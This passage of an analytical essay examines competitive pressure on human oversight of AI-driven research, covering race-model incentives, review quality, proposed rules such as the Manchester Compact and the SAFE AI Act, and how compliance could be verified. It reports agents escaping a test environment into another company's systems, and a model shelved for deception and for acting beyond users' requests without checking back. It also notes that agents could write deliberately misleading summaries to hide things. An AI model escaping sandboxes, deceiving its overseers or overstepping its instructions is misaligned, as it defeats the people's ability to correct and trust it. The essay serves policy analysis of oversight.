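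Such a rule also gives each team a reason to cheat. Suppose the five teams in the race model, with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, have all agreed to full safety. A team that secretly lowers its safety to 0.5 wins 69% of races instead of 20%. Half of its victories end in disaster, but its expected value still rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 35%. A promise alone would therefore protect weakly against cheating, even if every team prefers the agreement to an unrestricted race.

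### Keeping the reviewer but losing the review

A company with enough experts and tools to oversee its AI research may still decide that using them costs too much. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people achieve. They call the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the "oversight gap".

If overloaded reviewers start skimming, the company can still report that a person approved every experiment, and its speed penalty will look small. A small penalty is good only if reviewers still catch the flaws.

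The people who improve the research may do little to make it safe. In AutoResearchClaw, expert advice led to better papers, but none of that advice involved checking for deliberate sabotage by an agent. Suppose that good steering makes a project 10% faster and a separate check for sabotage makes it 8% slower. A study that measured the two together would find almost no penalty, but the company would go fastest by keeping the steering and dropping the check.

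Steering and review are not completely separate, though. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who lose hands-on contact with their systems may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Someone who has steered a project for weeks is probably more likely to notice that a result makes no sense than an inspector who sees only the final report. Steering could therefore maintain the skills that review depends on, so a company that drops it may also weaken its safety checks.

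AI tools could lower the penalty by reducing the effort needed for review. Agents leave detailed logs, and software can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human employees. If such tools reduced the slowdown in the opening example from 20% to 5%, the lead would last four times as long. But the amount of material to review may also grow. If the effort needed to review each experiment fell by 80% while the number of experiments rose tenfold, the total effort would double.

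Review by AI models might not be reliable enough either. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A company that replaces a human reviewer with an AI model would need another way to test that model's judgement.

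### Research on how people can guide agents

If the penalty depends partly on how people work with agents, researchers could try to reduce it directly. A programme of human-guided research would study how people can direct agents during the work, with as little delay as possible. Most discussion treats human review as a bottleneck at the end of the process, which makes removing it seem the obvious fix.

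The need for oversight is greatest in open-ended work, where agents may split an investigation into many lines of enquiry. If they pursue three directions at each of four stages, they produce 81 branches, and one wrong conclusion at the first stage can spoil 27 of them. A reviewer who sees only the final report is unlikely to trace the problem to its source.

A useful display would show the reviewer which directions the agents considered, why they dropped some, and which later results depend on each decision. It should draw on records of what the agents did rather than on the agents' own summaries, because an agent that misunderstood its results would probably write a misleading summary, and one that wanted to hide something could write one deliberately.

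To test whether such tools work, researchers could give several groups the same agent project with known flaws in it, but show each group a different display. They would count the flaws each group caught, the good ideas it wrongly rejected and the hours it added. Without those measurements, researchers could mistake a display that only made people feel well informed for one that works.

There are good reasons to doubt that tools for human guidance would help for long. Those built around the weaknesses of today's agents may be obsolete within a year. Agents may also develop research judgement as good as a person's, in which case frequent guidance would mostly slow them down. But people would still have to find out whether an agent had such judgement and was still pursuing the goal they had set. That can be hard to tell, because a researcher who abandons the original question may have lost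 sight of the goal or found a more important question.

Better guidance might speed up safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research may need more open-ended exploration, while capabilities researchers can often raise a score step by step. Publishing the tools would also lower the penalty for every company that used them, which in the race model leads everyone to choose more safety. But the tools would also help capabilities research, so their overall effect on the pace of AI development is uncertain.

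### What competition has done to oversight so far

A leading company will sometimes accept delays while its rivals keep working, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During security tests, its agents had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

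OpenAI was under some outside pressure when it made the decision. Just over a week earlier, according to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. It is therefore hard to say what OpenAI would have done if the break-in had stayed secret.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back for further directions.

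That second fault bears directly on the value of human steering. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. A model that rarely stops to ask saves its users time but gives them fewer chances to correct it. OpenAI judged that this model went too far in acting without asking.

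The setback to OpenAI seems to have been moderate. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers got a new Astra model one or two months later than planned. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A delayed release doesn't necessarily slow research by the same amount, because researchers can use a model that customers never see. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its models to be safe inside the company too.

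These events don't show that OpenAI would accept a large and permanent slowdown. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework under which the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles the race model, where one team cutting safeguards leads the others to do the same. The clause might also discourage a rival from cutting safeguards, since the rival would gain less if OpenAI followed. But if the rival cut them anyway and OpenAI followed, both companies would be less safe.

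In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that common rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped a test environment.

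The proposal doesn't settle where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI also supports voluntary standards that leading companies would adopt with or without government help. These could work if the penalty is small, but if it is large, each company would still face the same temptation as the five teams.

Companies also have an interest in how strict the rules are. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic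 said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Hashim's article is an opinion piece, but the dispute shows that a company can support regulation and still disagree with safety advocates about what the rules should require.

### Proposals for rules that cover everyone

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), describes a possible tipping point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

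The compact would have four parts. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The first and third parts could protect human oversight of research, but only if countries turn them into specific duties. "Able to step in" could mean that a person approves every large training run, or only that there is an untested emergency switch.

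The SAFE AI Act, a more specific draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. A limit on growth would reduce the reward for removing people from research, since a company that sped up its research would reach the limit sooner and then have to wait. Liability would make it easier to justify a small capability penalty for keeping people involved.

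In early December, the draft had one Republican supporter and was not law. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, the leader in the opening example would lose its three-month lead three months before they took effect. Another proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That alone wouldn't stop the company from using an unreleased model to do research without human review.

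National rules also have to account for foreign rivals. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier". Lifland and colleagues, who take this to mean controlling when developers create AI above a given level of capability, suggest that the United States could start with its own companies and seek an international agreement later. They argue that this would slow China too, but that depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American models. If Chinese companies rely on them very little, the rules would mostly slow American companies.

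### How anyone could check

A rule might limit what AI systems can do, or it might require people to take part in the research. Checking compliance with each kind of rule would need different evidence.

For the first kind, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put this idea forward a week before Altman and Brockman did. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p_i$ at each of $N$ places in a text, its perplexity is

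$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If the chance were one in four, its perplexity would be 4, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, but to compare scores, companies would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Perplexity also may not reflect improvements that matter. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

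Perplexity also can't show whether people are overseeing anything. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and finding that out requires testing the monitoring itself.

A company can easily satisfy a rule requiring human review without reviewing anything carefully. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every large training run. Inspectors could count the approvals in the company's records, but they would also need to know how long each took and how often the reviewer asked for changes. An approval given 30 seconds after a 40-page plan arrived would be suspicious, but one that took a week might be just as careless, because the plan could have spent that week in a queue.

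Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to motivate reviewers, and this could help here too. An inspector could insert 20 realistic flaws into the material without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer missed all of them, the inspector could be 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than 14% of such flaws. This would test the quality of the review directly, although a company that knew which flaws to expect could train its staff to find only those.

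OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. Because these runs can last weeks, this is a good place for an approval gate. But the examiner would depend heavily on what the developer chose to write down.

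A company could send a few projects through its approval gates and run the rest in secret. To detect this, inspectors could compare the total computing power of its chips with the amount its declared projects used. If a company had 100,000 chips and could account for only 90,000, the other 10,000 might be idle or running experiments without oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report information to governments in confidence, including the distribution of computing power, the use of AI in important decisions, and incidents in which AI systems undermined the research.

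Inspections deter a company from removing oversight only if its expected loss from being caught exceeds what it would gain. Suppose that removing oversight is worth $100 million to a company and inspectors would detect it 10% of the time. The fine would have to be more than $1 billion to deter the company. If government evaluators worked inside the company and detected it half the time, a fine of just over $200 million would be enough. In a race for a very large prize, even a huge fine might not deter a company, and the government would need the power to stop the work.

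Verification also affects how much competitors know about each other. In the race model, teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable anyone is, so publishing every company's scores could make the race more dangerous if no limit is in force. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could release some figures only as industry-wide totals. A regulator could then check each company without revealing to its rivals how close they were. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.
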